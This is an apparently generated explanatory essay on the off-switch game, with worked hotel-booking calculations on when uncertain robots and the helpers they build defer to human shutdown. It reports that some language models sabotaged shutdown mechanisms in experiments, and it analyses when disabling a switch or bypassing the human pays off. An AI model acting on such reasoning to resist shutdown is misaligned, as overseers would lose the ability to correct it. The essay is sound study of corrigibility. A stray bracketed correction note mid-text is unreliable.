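# Would a robot that defers to human shutdown out of uncertainty build helpers that defer too?

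## Why does an uncertain robot let itself be switched off?

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a mathematical model of when a robot has a reason to leave its off switch alone. In the model, a robot can act at once, wait for a human who is able to stop it, or switch itself off. If the robot's only goal is to do what the human wants, but it doesn't know exactly what that is, it can learn something from her decision to stop it or let it go on. It therefore does better on average by leaving the decision to her.

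The worry behind the model goes back at least to 1951, when Alan Turing imagined in a radio talk that people might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". A machine that pursues a fixed objective has a reason to resist this, because it will usually do worse at its objective once someone has cut the power. Avoiding shutdown is therefore a useful step towards almost any objective, even if nobody programs in a survival instinct. Stuart Russell, one of the paper's four authors, often uses the example of a robot sent for coffee, which cannot fetch any if it has been switched off. Researchers call a system "corrigible" if it accepts correction and shutdown by the people in charge. In 2015, Soares and colleagues made an early attempt to write down a corrigible agent by adjusting its goals so that it would have no reason to resist shutdown. At best, this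 made the agent indifferent to the switch, so it also had no reason to keep the switch working.

There is some evidence that shutdown resistance is a practical problem. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes experiments in which researchers warned language models that starting the next task would trigger a shutdown. Some models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and carried on with the task. The off-switch game doesn't clearly apply to these models, because it assumes an agent that maximises expected value. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to such a rule. The game gives a clear answer to the narrower question of what would make a machine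 that did reason this way want to keep its off switch working.

### The three moves and the incentive to defer

The robot moves first and has three options. It can act immediately, bypassing the human by disabling the switch or by some other means. It can switch itself off. Or it can propose the action to the human and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Write U for the value of the action to the human, measured against a switched-off robot, which counts as zero. The payoffs are then:

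| Robot's move | If the human would stop the action | If the human would let it proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The robot receives the same payoffs as the human. It has no separate interest in staying on, so it would resist being switched off only if it expected the human to be better off as a result. But the robot has only a probability distribution over the possible values of U, while the human chooses based on the true value. The robot may be uncertain about facts as well as about her preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even a robot that knew her preferences perfectly might lack some fact she has, and so might take an action that she knows would be disastrous.

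Now let π(U) be the probability that the human lets the action proceed when its value is U, and let E[·] stand for an average over the robot's beliefs. Waiting is worth E[π(U)U], since the robot collects U when she allows the action and nothing when she stops it. Acting at once is worth E[U]. The incentive to defer, where deferring means waiting and letting the human decide, is the gap between waiting and the better of the two alternatives:

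Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}

When Δ is positive, the robot waits. When Δ is negative, it takes whichever of its other two moves looks better on average, acting if E[U] is above zero and switching itself off if E[U] is below zero.

Russell gave an example in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), and Neth works through the numbers. A robot assistant must decide whether to book an expensive hotel for its owner, Alice. It does not know how much she would like the hotel, and it treats every value to her from −40 to 60 as equally likely. Booking without asking is therefore worth 10 on average, the midpoint of that range, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the robot asks, and Alice says yes exactly when the booking is good for her, there is a 60% chance she says yes, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average. Asking is then worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. So Δ is 18 − 10 = 8, and the robot asks.

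### Why waiting never loses with a rational human

In this model, a rational human stops an action exactly when it would be bad for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that with such a human, Δ is never negative, whatever the robot believes about U.

When U is positive, the human lets the action go ahead, so waiting yields U, the same as acting at once. When U is negative, she stops it, so waiting yields 0, the same as switching off. Waiting therefore matches the better alternative at every value of U, so it cannot be worse on average, and Δ ≥ 0. Acting at once does worse than waiting when U is negative, and switching off does worse when U is positive. If the robot gives some probability to both positive and negative values, both alternatives are worse on average, and Δ is strictly greater than zero.

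The 8 in the hotel example follows from the same argument. Compared with booking outright, asking saves Alice from a 40% chance of a bad booking with an average loss of 20, which is a gain of 8. Asking also gains 18 over doing nothing, because it keeps the good bookings. Δ is always the smaller of these two gains, because the robot compares asking with its best alternative.

As the robot grows more confident, its incentive to defer shrinks but never becomes negative. Neth shifts the range of possible values up so that it runs from −10 to 90, which makes the robot 90% sure that Alice will like the hotel. Booking outright is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so the robot still asks, but it gains only half a unit by doing so. Much of what follows depends on how small this gain can get.

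Hadfield-Menell and colleagues liken their theorem to an older result about the value of information. In 1967 I. J. Good proved that someone who maximises expected utility should never prefer to decide before seeing free evidence, because the evidence will either leave the decision unchanged or improve it. Alice's answer is evidence of this sort. It reveals whether U is positive or negative but not how large it is, and the robot needs only the sign to decide whether to book.

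This also explains why uncertainty about the goal has received so little attention in ordinary AI research. If no further evidence can arrive, a robot unsure of its objective behaves just like a robot certain that the objective is the average of the possibilities. With nobody to ask, the hotel robot would book, and so would a robot certain that the hotel was worth exactly 10. Russell argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that replacing the possible objectives with their average is harmless when the uncertainty can never be resolved, but a mistake when more evidence about the true objective might arrive. A human's decision whether to use the off switch is evidence of this kind.

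This argument works only if the human's decision depends on U. Suppose the hotel robot's request went through a faulty switch that approved 60% of bookings at random. Waiting would then be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, less than the 10 from booking outright, so Δ would be −4 (calculated here by applying the published formula to Russell's example). Alice also approves 60% of the time, but she is worth waiting for because she refuses the bad bookings. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast human shutdown with a lightning strike, which would disable the robot without giving it any information about whether its plan was good. The robot would therefore have good reason to put up a lightning rod.

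Good's theorem assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Neth doubts that real machines will meet these conditions. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and an agent that knows this should allow for the chance of updating badly. Under some respectable decision theories, such as those that give extra weight to worst cases, it can also be rational to turn down free information. These are reasons to doubt that Theorem 1 applies to a given machine, but they don't count against the theorem itself.

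### What happens when the robot is certain

Suppose instead that the robot is certain that U, the hotel's value to Alice, is exactly 10. If she is rational, she will say yes, so asking and booking outright are both worth 10, Δ is 0, and the robot is indifferent. But if there is even a 5% chance that she will say no by mistake, asking is worth 9.5 and Δ is −0.5. The robot is already sure that booking is right, so it expects no benefit from asking, only the risk that she will wrongly say no.

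Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state this as Corollary 1: a robot that is certain of the reward finds waiting optimal only if the human is rational. In symbols, when U is known and positive, Δ = −U(1 − π(U)), and when U is known and negative, Δ = Uπ(U). Neither can rise above zero, and each reaches zero only when the human makes the right choice every time. (The paper prints the two cases the other way round. This must be a slip, because it would reward a certain robot for deferring to a human who makes mistakes.)

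A robot can have a reason to defer when it is uncertain and the human knows better. Without that uncertainty, it is indifferent between deferring and going ahead, and the slightest doubt about the human's judgement makes it prefer going ahead. This is true even if the robot's certainty is unjustified. A robot that is wrongly certain the hotel is worth 10 will make the same calculation.

### A human who makes mistakes

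No one is rational in the sense of Theorem 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show her a big red off switch. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler can't judge whether it is doing it.

To put this into the model they use a noisy human, who sometimes chooses wrongly and does so more often when little is at stake. The probability that she lets the action proceed is

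π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where β measures how noisy she is, in the same units as U. As β goes to zero she becomes rational, and as β grows without limit she ends up tossing a coin. With β = 10, Alice would approve a booking worth 10 to her about 73% of the time and one worth 60 almost always, while a booking that would cost her 40 would get past her about 2% of the time.

This has only a modest effect in the hotel case. Putting β = 10 into the formula for Δ, with the range still −40 to 60, lowers the value of asking from 18 to about 16.5 and the incentive to defer from 8 to about 6.5. The drop is small because most of Alice's mistakes concern bookings that are nearly neutral for her, so they do her little harm. This too is a calculation from the published equations, not a published result.

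For a cleaner rule it helps to change the shape of the robot's beliefs. Let them follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with mean μ and variance σ². For this case Hadfield-Menell and colleagues split the incentive to defer into two parts:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess, and π′(U) is the rate at which her approval becomes more likely as the action gets better. The term against waiting, |μ| · Pr(C), is the value the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. The term in favour grows with how well her choices track the value of the action. It also scales with the variance of the robot's beliefs, so a robot that is nearly certain of the action's value gains little from waiting, even if she is a good judge.

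Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, a paper mainly about groups of agents, turned this into an exact threshold. With a bell-curve belief and a noisy human, their Theorem 1 is that Δ ≥ 0 exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

and Δ is zero only at the boundary. The proof rests on a neat trick. When μ is positive, the robot's alternative is to act, and Δ is (apart from its sign) the average of U weighted by the chance that Alice stops the action. That weighted average can be rewritten as the average of an odd function, one whose values at U and −U cancel, over a new bell curve of the same width whose centre has slid down from μ to μ − σ²/(2β). If the new centre sits exactly at zero, everything cancels and Δ is zero. If it lies above zero the positive values win and Δ is negative, so the robot acts. If it lies below, Δ is positive and the robot waits. The case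 of negative μ follows by symmetry, except that a robot which declines to wait then switches itself off.

If the hotel robot's belief is a normal distribution with the same mean (10) and variance (about 833) as before, σ is about 29. With β = 10, the threshold is 833/20, or about 42. The mean is well below that, so the robot asks, and Δ is about 5.6, calculated numerically.

If Alice and the mean stay the same but the robot's belief is sharper, with σ = 10, the threshold drops to 100/20 = 5. That is below the mean of 10, so the robot books without asking. Asking would have been worth about 8.7, against 10 for going ahead. The robot's behaviour switches at σ² = 2βμ = 200, or σ of about 14. With a rational Alice, the better-informed robot would still have asked, for a gain of about 0.8. Alice's noise changes the decision only because that gain is so small.

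Neth gets a similar reversal from a different kind of error. In his version, Alice's answer has a small fixed probability ε of being misleading, however much is at stake, perhaps because the line is bad, she is fooling herself, or she has a strategic reason not to be candid. For the confident robot, whose range ran from −10 to 90, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε and acting without asking is worth 40, so it stops asking once ε passes about 1.2%. Neth does not do the calculation for the running example, but the same arithmetic gives 18 − 26ε for asking against 10 for not asking, so that robot keeps asking until ε reaches nearly 31%. It tolerates more error because asking starts with an advantage of 8, compared with 0.5 for the confident robot.

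Neth's case also shows that the comparison with Good's theorem fails because deferring means giving up the choice. Suppose ε is 2%. If the confident robot could hear Alice's answer and still decide for itself, listening could do no harm, and it would book regardless of what she said. A robot can place some value on a human's information, or at least not object to it, and still refuse to be bound by her decision. Neth grants that refusing may be rational from the robot's standpoint. He objects that the approach then relies on the robot's starting beliefs being sensible, when its appeal was that nobody would have to specify a correct objective in advance. Correct starting beliefs about what people want are presumably no easier to specify.

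[Correction to the paragraph above: its last sentence is a stray drafting note and should be deleted, and "we are then relying on" should read "people are then relying on". The section continues here.]

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) replaced the bell curve with any beliefs about U, and the noise formula with any pattern of human error. They treated the erring human as a rational player with a randomly drawn utility function, and found that the robot's choice then depends on five numbers: the probability that U is positive, its average size when positive and when negative, and the human's reliability in each case. These five are enough only if her reliability depends on the sign of U and not on its size, which is true of Neth's misleading answers but not of the noisy human. Benavoli and colleagues object to treating human error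 this way, because it makes an erring human into someone who is trying to minimise her own utility.

### Asking costs, and a robot on its own

So far we have assumed that the robot loses nothing by asking Alice. In practice, she may be asleep, or the room may go to someone else while she decides. Let c be the value lost each time an agent waits for the human's decision. The robot then waits only if Δ is greater than c, so Δ is also the most value it would give up to ask. In the running example with a rational Alice, Δ is 8. For the confident robot, Δ is half a unit, and a short delay could lose that much.

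In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) say the result rests on several key assumptions, including that asking the human carries no penalty, that she is rational, and that the game lasts a single round. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider framework in which a robot learns what a human wants by interacting with her.) The single round matters because a robot that is switched off in a longer game loses the chance to learn and act later, as well as the current booking.

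Another assumption is that the robot does everything itself, but software agents can create other agents. An assistant arranging a trip might start a second program to handle the hotel, or train a replacement for itself. In this report, the builder is the robot that creates another agent, and a helper is the agent it creates, whether a subagent that works alongside the builder or a successor that takes over from it. A helper has its own beliefs, which may be less uncertain than the builder's, and it may face a different asking cost.

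The off-switch game has one robot and no helpers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot could represent all AI systems together, but then a builder and its helper would be one player with one set of beliefs, so they couldn't disagree about whether to wait. One of their proposed extensions adds a second human, but none adds a second robot. The game therefore doesn't show whether a helper would ask Alice about a booking if the robot that handed it over would have asked her.

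## What beliefs would the robot give a helper?

Suppose the hotel robot hands the booking over to a helper. Adding one stage to the off-switch game shows what the robot would want the helper to believe. First the robot, as builder, chooses the helper's beliefs about U, the value of the booking to Alice. The helper then either books at once, waits for Alice or switches itself off. Alice's off switch works on the helper as it did on the robot, and both machines want whatever is best for Alice. The extra stage and the figures for helpers that follow extend the published equations and are not themselves published results. The extension is small, since Wängberg and colleagues stress that the game models any situation in which an agent can leave a decision to a human.

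Suppose for now that the helper learns nothing the builder didn't already know. The builder then values a helper by the expected payoff of its actions under the builder's beliefs. If U is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, a helper that books at once is worth 10 to the builder, and one that switches itself off is worth 0. One that waits for a rational Alice is worth 18 − c, where c is the value lost by asking her. So the builder gains 8 − c by creating a helper that waits instead of one that books at once.

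That 8 is the builder's own Δ. Alice gets the same bookings and the same asking cost whether the builder or the helper asks her. So whatever makes deferring worthwhile for the builder also makes it worthwhile to have a helper that defers.

The simplest way to get such a helper is to copy the builder's beliefs into it. A helper with the same beliefs, goal and three moves will rank the moves as the builder would, so it will always choose the one the builder thinks best. The table compares a copy with three alternatives that share its average of 10. One of them, a fixed-estimate helper, treats the builder's average as certain. The last two columns give the helper's move and its value to the builder.

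| Helper's beliefs about U | Most it would give up to ask | If asking costs 2 | If asking costs 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 (a copy) | 8 | waits: 16 | books: 10 |
| −5 to 25 (sharper) | 0.4 | books: 10 | books: 10 |
| −90 to 110 (more spread out) | 20.25 | waits: 16 | waits: 6 |
| exactly 10 (fixed estimate) | 0 | books: 10 | books: 10 |

No other beliefs work better than a copy of the robot's own, but others often work equally well. If asking reduces the payoff by 2, any range centred on 10 that extends at least 24 in each direction will make the helper ask, and the builder has no reason to prefer one such range to another. With the copy, the helper makes the right choice however much asking reduces the payoff, so the builder needn't know in advance how busy Alice will be.

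This result is stronger than those of some other approaches to corrigibility. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) has an example in which an agent can build a second assembly line, run either by a sub-agent that obeys a stop signal or by one that costs the same to build but can't process the signal. One version of the agent is indifferent between the two, and needs a further correction to rule out the unstoppable one. The builder in the hotel example prefers a helper that Alice can stop and that will wait for her, as long as asking costs less than 8.

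### A helper that takes the average as certain

Still, a fixed-estimate helper is attractive because the builder has to pass on only one number for each action the helper might take. This loses nothing if the helper has nobody to ask, because for any fixed plan, averaging the possible rewards before adding them up gives the same total as averaging them afterwards.

The off switch breaks this equivalence because the value of waiting can't be calculated from the average of U alone. Waiting for a rational Alice is worth max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0, which averages 18 over the builder's beliefs. If the builder averages U first, it gets max(10, 0), which is 10. The difference of 8 is the value of Alice's refusals, and a helper that is certain U is 10 assigns them no value because it doesn't expect her to refuse.

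Like any robot that is certain of U, the fixed-estimate helper is indifferent between asking and booking when Alice is rational and asking is free. If asking reduces the payoff by even 0.01, the helper books. It believes this leaves Alice 0.01 units better off, but by the builder's estimate she is 7.99 units worse off. Noise in Alice's choices also makes the helper book. If β is 10, it values asking at only 7.3, although asking is still worth about 16.5 to the builder.

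A helper certain that the hotel is worth v has no reason to wait, whatever v is, because it expects at most max(v, 0) − c from waiting and can get max(v, 0) without waiting. For example, if the builder's range ran from −60 to 40, the average would be −10, and the fixed-estimate helper would switch itself off. It would then lose the good bookings Alice would have approved, which are worth 8 before the cost of asking.

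Another idea is to make the helper certain that Alice never gives a misleading answer, so that it has less reason to bypass her. Neth considers hard-wiring this belief into a machine but is doubtful. It may not be feasible, depending on how the machine is trained, and a machine that couldn't conceive of people misleading it would do badly at tasks such as the board game Diplomacy. The belief also wouldn't give the fixed-estimate helper a reason to defer, because complete trust in Alice only makes that helper indifferent.

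If the builder didn't hold this belief itself, it wouldn't want to install it in an uncertain helper. Take the confident robot from before, whose range ran from −10 to 90, and suppose there is a 2% chance that Alice's answer is misleading. The builder calculates that asking is worth about 39.7 and booking is worth 40. A helper with naive faith in Alice would value asking at 40.5 and would ask, losing about 0.3 by the builder's estimate. The builder wants the best result for Alice and has no separate preference for helpers that defer.

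### Too little uncertainty and too much

In a section of their 2017 paper that bears directly on the builder's choice, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a designer programming a robot for a customer she has never met. She knows from market research how the value of the action varies across customers, and the robot will receive a noisy indication of how much this customer would value it. The designer can make the robot more uncertain by programming it to treat the indication as less reliable than it is.

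They calculated how the game's value to the customer changed with the spread of the robot's beliefs. The value was highest when the spread matched that of the true posterior, the beliefs that correct updating on the evidence would produce. Further uncertainty kept raising Δ, giving the robot more incentive to wait, but reduced the value to the customer. The loss for a given Δ was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from. They conclude that an overconfident agent will be difficult to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

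When asking is free and the human is rational, waiting is the best move. Extra uncertainty can still do harm, because the helper has to choose what to ask about. Say there are two hotels, and the helper can ask Alice about only one of them. The first is worth 10 to the average customer and the second is worth 5, each with a variance of 800. Alice's remarks suggest values of 0 and 35, with noise that also has a variance of 800. Correct updating puts each estimate halfway between the customer average and the value her remarks suggest, which gives 5 for the first hotel and 20 for the second. A helper with these beliefs asks about the second hotel, and asking is worth about 21.7.

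A helper that believed the noise in Alice's remarks was nine times as large would move its estimates only a tenth of the way toward them. It would put the hotels at 9 and 8 and ask about the first, which is worth only 10.7. It would be willing to be stopped, but it would have largely ignored what Alice told it. A helper that believed her remarks were exact would trust them too much. It would be certain that the second hotel was worth 35 and, if asking had even the slightest cost, would book it without asking, for a true average of 20.

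A builder in the designer's place would therefore neither increase nor reduce the helper's uncertainty. A human designer might increase it if she feared that her market research was wrong and would give up some value for a machine that is easier to stop. The builder doesn't have this reason in the same way, because a correct posterior already includes any doubt it has about its evidence.

This arrangement is weak because the builder can only aim at what it takes to be the true posterior. If it has wrongly concluded that the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice, a faithful copy will be just as wrong and will give up at most half a unit to ask her. Neth's complaint that deference depends on sensible starting beliefs applies to the helper as much as to the builder.

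### After Alice has said yes

The builder might also ask Alice itself, then create a helper only to carry out the booking. Once a rational Alice has approved, the builder knows that U isn't negative. Its beliefs now run from 0 to 60, with an average of 30. Asking her again couldn't prevent a bad booking, so Δ for that booking is 0. A fixed-estimate helper that is certain U is 30 will do exactly what a helper with the full range would do at its best. If passing on the uncertainty has any downside, the builder therefore has no reason to do it.

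Asking first and then delegating is worth 18 − c, the same as delegating to a helper that asks. If both the robot and the helper ask, the value drops to 18 − 1.6c, because Alice approves 60% of the time and the helper's question then subtracts another c.

In the hotel example, asking a noisy Alice a second time doesn't help, even though her first yes could have been a mistake. With β = 10, an approved booking is worth about 27.5 on average. If the helper asked again and her mistakes were independent, that would fall to about 27.4. Her first answer has already removed most of the bad bookings, so she is now slightly more likely to veto a good booking by mistake than to catch a bad one that matters.

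So a builder that has deferred properly may build a helper that doesn't ask. This reasoning applies only to the booking Alice approved, not to another hotel the helper might find later.

### A reward as evidence

In practice, a builder may be unable to write a probability distribution into a helper and have to give it a reward function instead, meaning a rule that scores outcomes. A helper that takes the rule literally is a fixed-estimate helper. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed a robot that avoids this by treating the reward it was given as evidence of the reward its designer intended, and remaining uncertain about whatever that evidence doesn't settle.

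The method starts from the observation that designers write rewards with particular situations in mind. It assumes that a designer is more likely to write a given reward if that reward would produce good behaviour in those situations:

P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(k · V)

Here V is the average intended reward earned by the behaviour that the written reward produces in the situations the designer had in mind, and k measures how good she is at writing rewards. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer a distribution over intended rewards from the written one. If two possible intended rewards would have led to the same behaviour in those situations, the robot should treat the written reward as supporting them equally.

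In the hotel case, suppose the builder wrote the helper's reward considering only non-smoking hotels, so the reward gives smoke no value, good or bad. A literal helper that finds a cheap hotel full of smokers will conclude that smoke doesn't matter. A helper using inverse reward design will notice that any view about smoke would have led to the same bookings among the hotels the builder considered. It is therefore unsure about this hotel and has a reason to ask Alice.

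Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues tested the method in a simulated grid world. The designer's map had dirt, grass and a target but no lava, while 5% of the squares on the test map were lava. Robots that took the written reward literally often drove through the lava, while robots using the new method largely avoided it. This held even when the robot worked from raw readings instead of a sensor labelled "lava". All the methods did worse when the robot first sorted each square into one of the terrain types it knew, because it then classified some of the lava as the target.

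The robots needed more than uncertainty to do this. According to the paper's appendix, a robot maximising its average reward would ignore the uncertainty, for the reason given above, so the experimenters made their robots plan for the worst of a sample of plausible rewards. This works, but a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. The experimenters expected it would be better to use the uncertainty to ask the designer follow-up questions. The off-switch game lets a robot ask such a question, and a helper that can ask Alice doesn't have to assume the worst about every unfamiliar hotel.

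Inverse reward design covers a designer who knows what she wants but hasn't thought of every situation, but the builder doesn't know what Alice wants. If it writes down 10 because that is the midpoint of its range, −40 to 60, a helper could correctly conclude that the builder meant to write 10 and still not learn the range. The helper could compensate by assuming that the builder is a poor designer (a low k), or by modeling the builder as guessing about what Alice wants. The 2017 experiments used only a simple model of designers' errors, with rewards that were weighted sums of known features, and more realistic error models were left for later work.

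### Helpers with beliefs and values of their own

So far the builder has been able to give a helper that shares its goal any beliefs it likes. Theorists call the harder problem of building a more capable successor that still pursues its maker's goals "robust delegation". A builder that can't write out its goals in full can't simply check the successor against them. It may have to decide whether to rely on a helper without knowing exactly what that helper believes or wants.

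In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when it is rational to delegate under this kind of uncertainty. They distinguish trusting an agent with every possible decision from trusting it with a particular kind. Dorst and colleagues (2021) proved that you would be willing to hand every possible decision to an agent that shares your values if and only if you have total trust in it. Total trust means that if you learn the agent expects some quantity to be at least t, you then expect it to be at least t yourself.

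The fixed-estimate helper fails this test. It is 100% sure that Alice will like the hotel, while the builder, knowing this, still puts the chance at 60%. By the theorem, the builder must be unwilling to leave some decision to this helper. One such decision is whether to book the hotel when asking Alice first has only a small downside.

The condition is stricter when values may differ too. Herrmann and colleagues prove that, given some technical assumptions, someone is willing to delegate every decision to an agent only if they would adopt its preferences after learning what it believes and wants. Few real agents would meet this condition. Delegating a narrower range of decisions is easier to justify, because the agent's better information can outweigh some difference in values.

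One of their examples shows how the balance can tip. A box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and a person (also called Alice) earns 2 on average by always opening it. Her agent Bob gets to see one of the values that isn't in the box. If he shared her values, this would let him earn her about 2.33. But opening the box is worth either 4 more or 3 less to Bob than to her, with even odds. Adding up the twelve cases listed in the paper, he earns her about 1.92, so she does slightly better to decide for herself. (The paper's own score puts him further behind, partly because its total leaves out two of his correct openings.)

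In these examples Bob's decision is final. An off switch would let Alice veto a bad choice, but only if the helper waits for her. Copying the builder's uncertainty is enough to make the helper wait only if it also shares the builder's goal. A helper could have exactly the builder's beliefs about the hotel but also count every booking as worth a bonus to itself. It would still learn from Alice's answer, but it would lose the bonus whenever she refused. The bookings she would refuse are worth −20 to her on average, so once the bonus exceeds 20, the helper prefers to book without asking, even if asking carries no penalty.

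A builder that had to use such a helper would have a reason to distort the helper's beliefs. Suppose the bonus is 30. If the helper believed that U ranged from −90 to 110, it would expect the refused bookings to be worth −45 on average, and it would wait. *Confidence and Organizations* (Espitia, 2026) studies a similar choice in economics, where a firm picks an employee based on how he interprets evidence that only he will see. If their preferences are fully aligned, the firm does best with an employee who reads the evidence correctly, which agrees with the 2017 result for designers. Distortion can help the firm when the conflict between them varies with the evidence. For instance, a chief executive whose manager is reluctant to penalise poor work may do better if the manager is overconfident in his own assessments.

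The employee in Espitia's model has no one to ask, so the model doesn't show how much uncertainty would make a biased helper wait. In that model, distorting the employee's beliefs has no advantage when the bias is the same whatever the evidence, as with a fixed bonus. Adding an off switch changes this, because the builder is then trying to influence whether the helper asks as well as what it chooses.

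The builder could instead leave the helper's beliefs alone and restrict what it may do. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) looks for the rule that minimises a principal's worst-case regret when a better-informed agent has his own interests. The best rule lets the agent stay with a default or choose from a range some distance away from it, and the principal partly randomises where that range begins and ends. Because of the gap, small reasons aren't enough to justify leaving the default. For a booking helper, the default might be to book nothing. This would limit the damage from a helper that is too inclined to book, without making it less certain about what Alice wants.

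## Why does a helper that knows more have less reason to defer?

A builder often creates a helper because the helper can find out things the builder can't. The hotel helper might read Alice's old travel receipts to see what she paid for and what she complained about before deciding what to do. On average, what it learns will reduce its incentive to defer or leave it unchanged. A short calculation gives the exact size of the reduction.

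### What evidence does to Δ

Δ has two parts, the value of waiting and the value of the best choice the helper could make without Alice, and evidence affects them differently.

Alice's decision depends on what the hotel is worth to her, not on what the helper believes, so if the helper always waits, the same bookings go ahead whether or not it has read the receipts. Good news makes waiting look more valuable and bad news makes it look less valuable, but these changes cancel out on average because the value of waiting is linear in the helper's beliefs. If the helper thinks two possibilities are equally likely, the value of waiting is the average of its values under each.

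Without Alice, the helper's best choice is worth max{E[U], 0}. Evidence can raise this value on average, because the helper can book after good news and switch itself off after bad news. The function is convex because, plotted against E[U], it is flat up to zero and then rises. The average of its values at two points is therefore never less than its value at their midpoint.

Now write S for the evidence and Δ_S for the incentive to defer once the helper has seen it. Averaging over everything S might reveal gives

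E[Δ_S] = Δ − V(S), where V(S) = E[max{E[U | S], 0}] − max{E[U], 0}

The average incentive to defer falls by exactly V(S), the value of the evidence to an agent that has to choose between acting and switching off with nobody to ask. V(S) is never negative, by Good's theorem, so the evidence never raises the average incentive to defer. The equality between the fall and V(S) follows from the published definition of Δ but is not a published result.

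The identity holds whether Alice is rational or noisy, as long as her answer depends on U and not on what the helper has read. If she is rational, waiting for her is worth as much as knowing U exactly. Δ is then the value of perfect information about U, and no evidence can be worth more than that. The receipts and Alice's answer both let the helper avoid bad bookings while keeping good ones, so the more the helper gains from the receipts, the less Alice's answer can add.

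Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plotted Δ against the spread of the robot's beliefs with the average held fixed, and Δ shrinks to zero as the spread does. Learning usually moves the average too. It may move in either direction, but its expected distance from zero can only grow or stay the same, and in the same plots Δ falls as the average moves away from zero. So a helper that learns something useful tends to lose its reason to wait, both because it is less uncertain and because it has a clearer idea of which choice is better.

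### The hotel helper reads the receipts

Suppose the helper can learn from the receipts only whether the hotel is worth more or less to Alice than 10, the midpoint of the builder's range of −40 to 60. Half the time it is worth more, and the helper then believes its value is between 10 and 60, with an average of 35. A rational Alice would approve any booking in that range, so asking her and booking without asking are both worth 35, and Δ is 0.

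The other half of the time, the range is −40 to 10, with an average of −15. If it couldn't ask Alice, the helper would switch itself off and get 0. But she still has a 20% chance of liking the hotel, in which case the booking would be worth 5 on average. Asking her is therefore worth 1, which is 1 more than switching off, so Δ is 1.

Averaged over the two cases, Δ is 0.5 for the helper, compared with 8 for the builder. The drop of 7.5 equals what a helper with nobody to ask would gain by reading the receipts. Without reading them, it would book and get 10. After reading them, it would get 35 half the time and 0 the other half, for an average of 17.5.

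The builder has good reason to want a helper that reads the receipts and never asks. If asking lowers the builder's payoff by 2, this helper is worth 17.5 to the builder, compared with 16 for one that always asks and 17 for one that asks only after bad news. Asking only after bad news is worse than never asking because the answer is worth 1 in those cases, less than the 2 lost by asking.

For any asking cost between 1 and 8, the builder would ask Alice if it were handling the booking itself, but the best helper with access to the receipts would never ask. The builder and helper have the same goal and started with the same beliefs. The builder could require its helper to ask every time, but at an asking cost of 2, it would expect this requirement to lose 1.5 on average.

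If asking is free, a helper that always asks is worth 18 and one that never asks is worth 17.5, because Alice can identify a few good bookings in the lower half of the range that can't be identified from the receipts. But the builder has no reason to require a question every time, since a helper that asks only after bad news is also worth 18. For costs between 0 and 1, asking only after bad news is the best policy. At a cost of 0.5, it is worth 17.75, while always asking and never asking are each worth 17.5.

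The more value is lost by asking Alice, the more the builder should be willing to give up to inform its helper. The receipts add nothing to the value of the best helper when asking loses nothing, 1.5 when asking loses 2, and the full 7.5 when it loses 8 or more. Small losses can also add up over many decisions. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* gives the example of a household robot that asks whether to shut off before picking up a mug or rinsing a plate, and so demands too much attention to be of much use.

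### Other sources of information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise a related problem at the end of their 2017 paper. In their model, the robot can learn about the objective only from the human's use of the off switch. If there were other sources of information, they warn, the robot might have an incentive to disable its switch, learn from one of them, and then decide for itself.

In the hotel example, disabling the switch and relying on the receipts is worth 17.5. If Alice is rational and asking is free, waiting for her is worth more, and the identity implies that no other source of information could do better than match her. This plan beats always waiting once asking costs more than 0.5. But until the cost reaches 1, a robot does better still if it reads the receipts, leaves its switch alone, and asks Alice only after bad news. Above 1, asking her isn't worth the cost, whatever the receipts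 show. A helper can end up in this position without any such plan, because its builder gave it the receipts.

The other source of information may be Alice herself. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the human first sends the robot a message comparing options. The robot learns from these comparisons and then chooses among its usual three moves. In the paper's example, a cook compares risottos that differ only in their amount of butter. She prefers 6.5 to 3.5, for instance, and 3.5 to 8.5. The robot works out which curves could describe how much she enjoys each amount, first from eight such comparisons and then from thirty.

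The robot can't work out exactly how much she enjoys each risotto, however many comparisons she makes, because many different curves would produce the same choices. But to choose between her usual recipe and a new one, it only needs to know which she prefers, and once it is certain of that, asking her can't improve the choice.

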